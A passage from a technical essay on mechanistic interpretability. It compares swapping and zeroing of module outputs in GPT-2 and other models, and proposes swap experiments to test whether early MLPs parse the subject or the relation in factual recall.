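The answer and the confidence signal probably depend on much of the same retrieval, but the zero ablations alone don't establish this. A third measurement would help, such as a probe on the same vector for whether the question is multiple choice. If the ablations disturbed that probe just as much, general damage would be the better explanation.

### Swapping content instead of deleting it

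Deleting an output can't show what the output was about. Replacing it with the output from a chosen prompt can, if the experimenter controls what the two prompts have in common. Guo, Du and Chen, whose swap of one MLP output for "Yahoo! Tech" came up earlier, turned this into a systematic comparison at the final position. They adapted a Sobol index, a standard measure of how much an output's variance depends on one input:

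$$\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. The squared difference in $Y$ between two unrelated prompts averages $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so a value of 1 means the swap disturbs the output as much as switching to a random prompt would. If swapping a module's output does more harm than zeroing it, they infer that the module carries content that matters for the task. If zeroing does more harm, they infer that later computation depends on the output being present, largely regardless of its content.

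The first MLP in GPT-2 small ranked 9th among the model's 24 modules by zero ablation, 11th by direct logit attribution and 13th by a gradient-based estimate of patching, but first by sensitivity to swapped content.

To find out what content it carries, Guo, Du and Chen chose donor prompts that shared the subject, the relation or neither with the original prompt. They used 47 subjects that appear in at least three relations and 141 prompt pairs per condition.

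| What the donor prompt shares | Swap effect, first MLP | Swap effect, attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The relation | 0.081 | About the same |
| The subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

The first MLP's output at the final position therefore depends mostly on how the prompt states the relation, for example "is a citizen of" or "performs". Attention in layer 9 (the tenth of 12) carries mostly information about the subject. Larger models show the same order, with the relation affecting the final position before the subject does.

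The swap does not yet establish that the first MLP parses the relation. That module receives only the last token and the output of the first attention module. Prompts for the same relation often end in the same word, so the swap may mostly replace "by" with "in". Guo, Du and Chen describe the module as sensitive to the relation or the template, which is compatible with this explanation. Swapping between relations whose prompts both end in "of", such as one answered by a city and one by a sport, would better test whether the module responds to more than the last word.

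Their own controls also show a large generic effect. Replacing the first MLP's output with random noise had an effect of 0.101, more than half the 0.181 from matched factual donors. Donors from the name-completion task, which states no factual relation, had an effect of 0.196. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, only differences between donors are evidence about content, so the comparison between donors that share the relation and donors that share the subject still counts as evidence.

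The first MLP's jump from 9th place to 1st may partly reflect the scoring. It also ranked first when outputs were replaced with their averages and the damage was scored with the same squared measure. Squaring gives extra weight to a few very large changes, and the swap effects varied widely, reaching 0.93 for one relation while half of the 22 relations stayed at 0.10 or below. So deletion may not underrate this module as much as the ranks suggest.

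The label also doesn't apply consistently across tasks or models. In name completion, zeroing the first MLP did more harm than swapping it, the opposite of the result for factual recall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention module had the largest swap effect on factual recall, but zeroing it did far more harm.

Another experiment comes close to what Hu and colleagues ask for, because it measures later components. Guo, Du and Chen swapped the first MLP's output in GPT-2, then held the late attention and MLP modules at the final position to their normal outputs. This removed 82% of the disturbance, most of it through the MLPs. The late modules evidently respond to the first MLP's output, so that output doesn't simply pass through the residual stream to the prediction.

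### A test for parsing at the subject position

Because of the causal mask, a module at "Needle" in a subject-first prompt can parse at most the subject part of the query. A swap between two prompts can test for that. The receiving prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the donor is "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in the year". The experimenter copies the MLP outputs at the donor's last subject token to "Needle", and compares several possible answers:

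| Answer that gains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | The outputs specify the Eiffel Tower, and the original question still selects the attribute |
| "1889" | The outputs carry the donor's question, or the answer to it |
| "Seattle" stays on top | Other components determine the subject, or the swap was too small |
| None of these | The swap disrupts the model without passing on a subject |

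"Paris" is the result that a parsing claim needs. The answer changes to the donor's attribute while the question stays the same.

With these prompts, though, the mask guarantees half of the result, because it also keeps the donor's question out of the outputs at "Tower". To test whether the question survives the swap, the prompts must put the relation first, as in "The city that is home to the Space Needle is" and "The year that saw the opening of the Eiffel Tower was". The outputs from the second prompt, the donor, could then carry the request for a year. If the answer is still "Paris", the swapped outputs specify the subject separately from the question. If it is "1889", the module mixes the two, as early layers in LLaDA seem to do.

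Parsing also predicts that all attributes change together. After the swap, the model should answer "Paris" when asked for the city, "1889" for the year, and "France" for the country. If only the city changes, the swapped outputs carry that fact rather than the building's identity.

If a donor shares one attribute with the original subject, the swap should preserve that attribute. Pike Place Market is also in Seattle, but it opened in 1907. Swapping in its outputs should keep the city as "Seattle" and change the year from "1962" to "1907". A swap that damages the model generally would also lower the probability of "Seattle".

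To test a module's causal role, the experimenter has to swap that module's output. Agarwal's early-layer swaps at the subject token changed nearly every answer, but copying an entire early vector is nearly the same as typing a different name into the prompt, so almost any model that has learned the facts would pass this test. Swapping only the MLP outputs is a harder test, but a failure is harder to interpret because the rest of the vector still represents the original subject, the Space Needle, and later layers may not be able to process the mixture.

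Even a clean change to "Paris" doesn't show whether the early MLPs identified the Eiffel Tower or retrieved its attributes, since either would lead to the same answers. In a variant of the severing test that can help distinguish them, the experimenter swaps the early MLP outputs but fixes the later MLP outputs at "Needle" to their values from the Space Needle prompt. If the answer returns to "Seattle", the swapped outputs probably identified the building, and later MLPs had to retrieve its city. However, the fixed outputs also keep adding information about Seattle, so the experimenter needs to compare this result with one where the later MLPs are fixed to their average outputs. If the answer stays "Paris", the swapped outputs need no more MLP processing at that position. They may already contain the city, or attention at the final position may derive it from the building's identity, which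 the weights of some attention heads in GPT-2 would allow.
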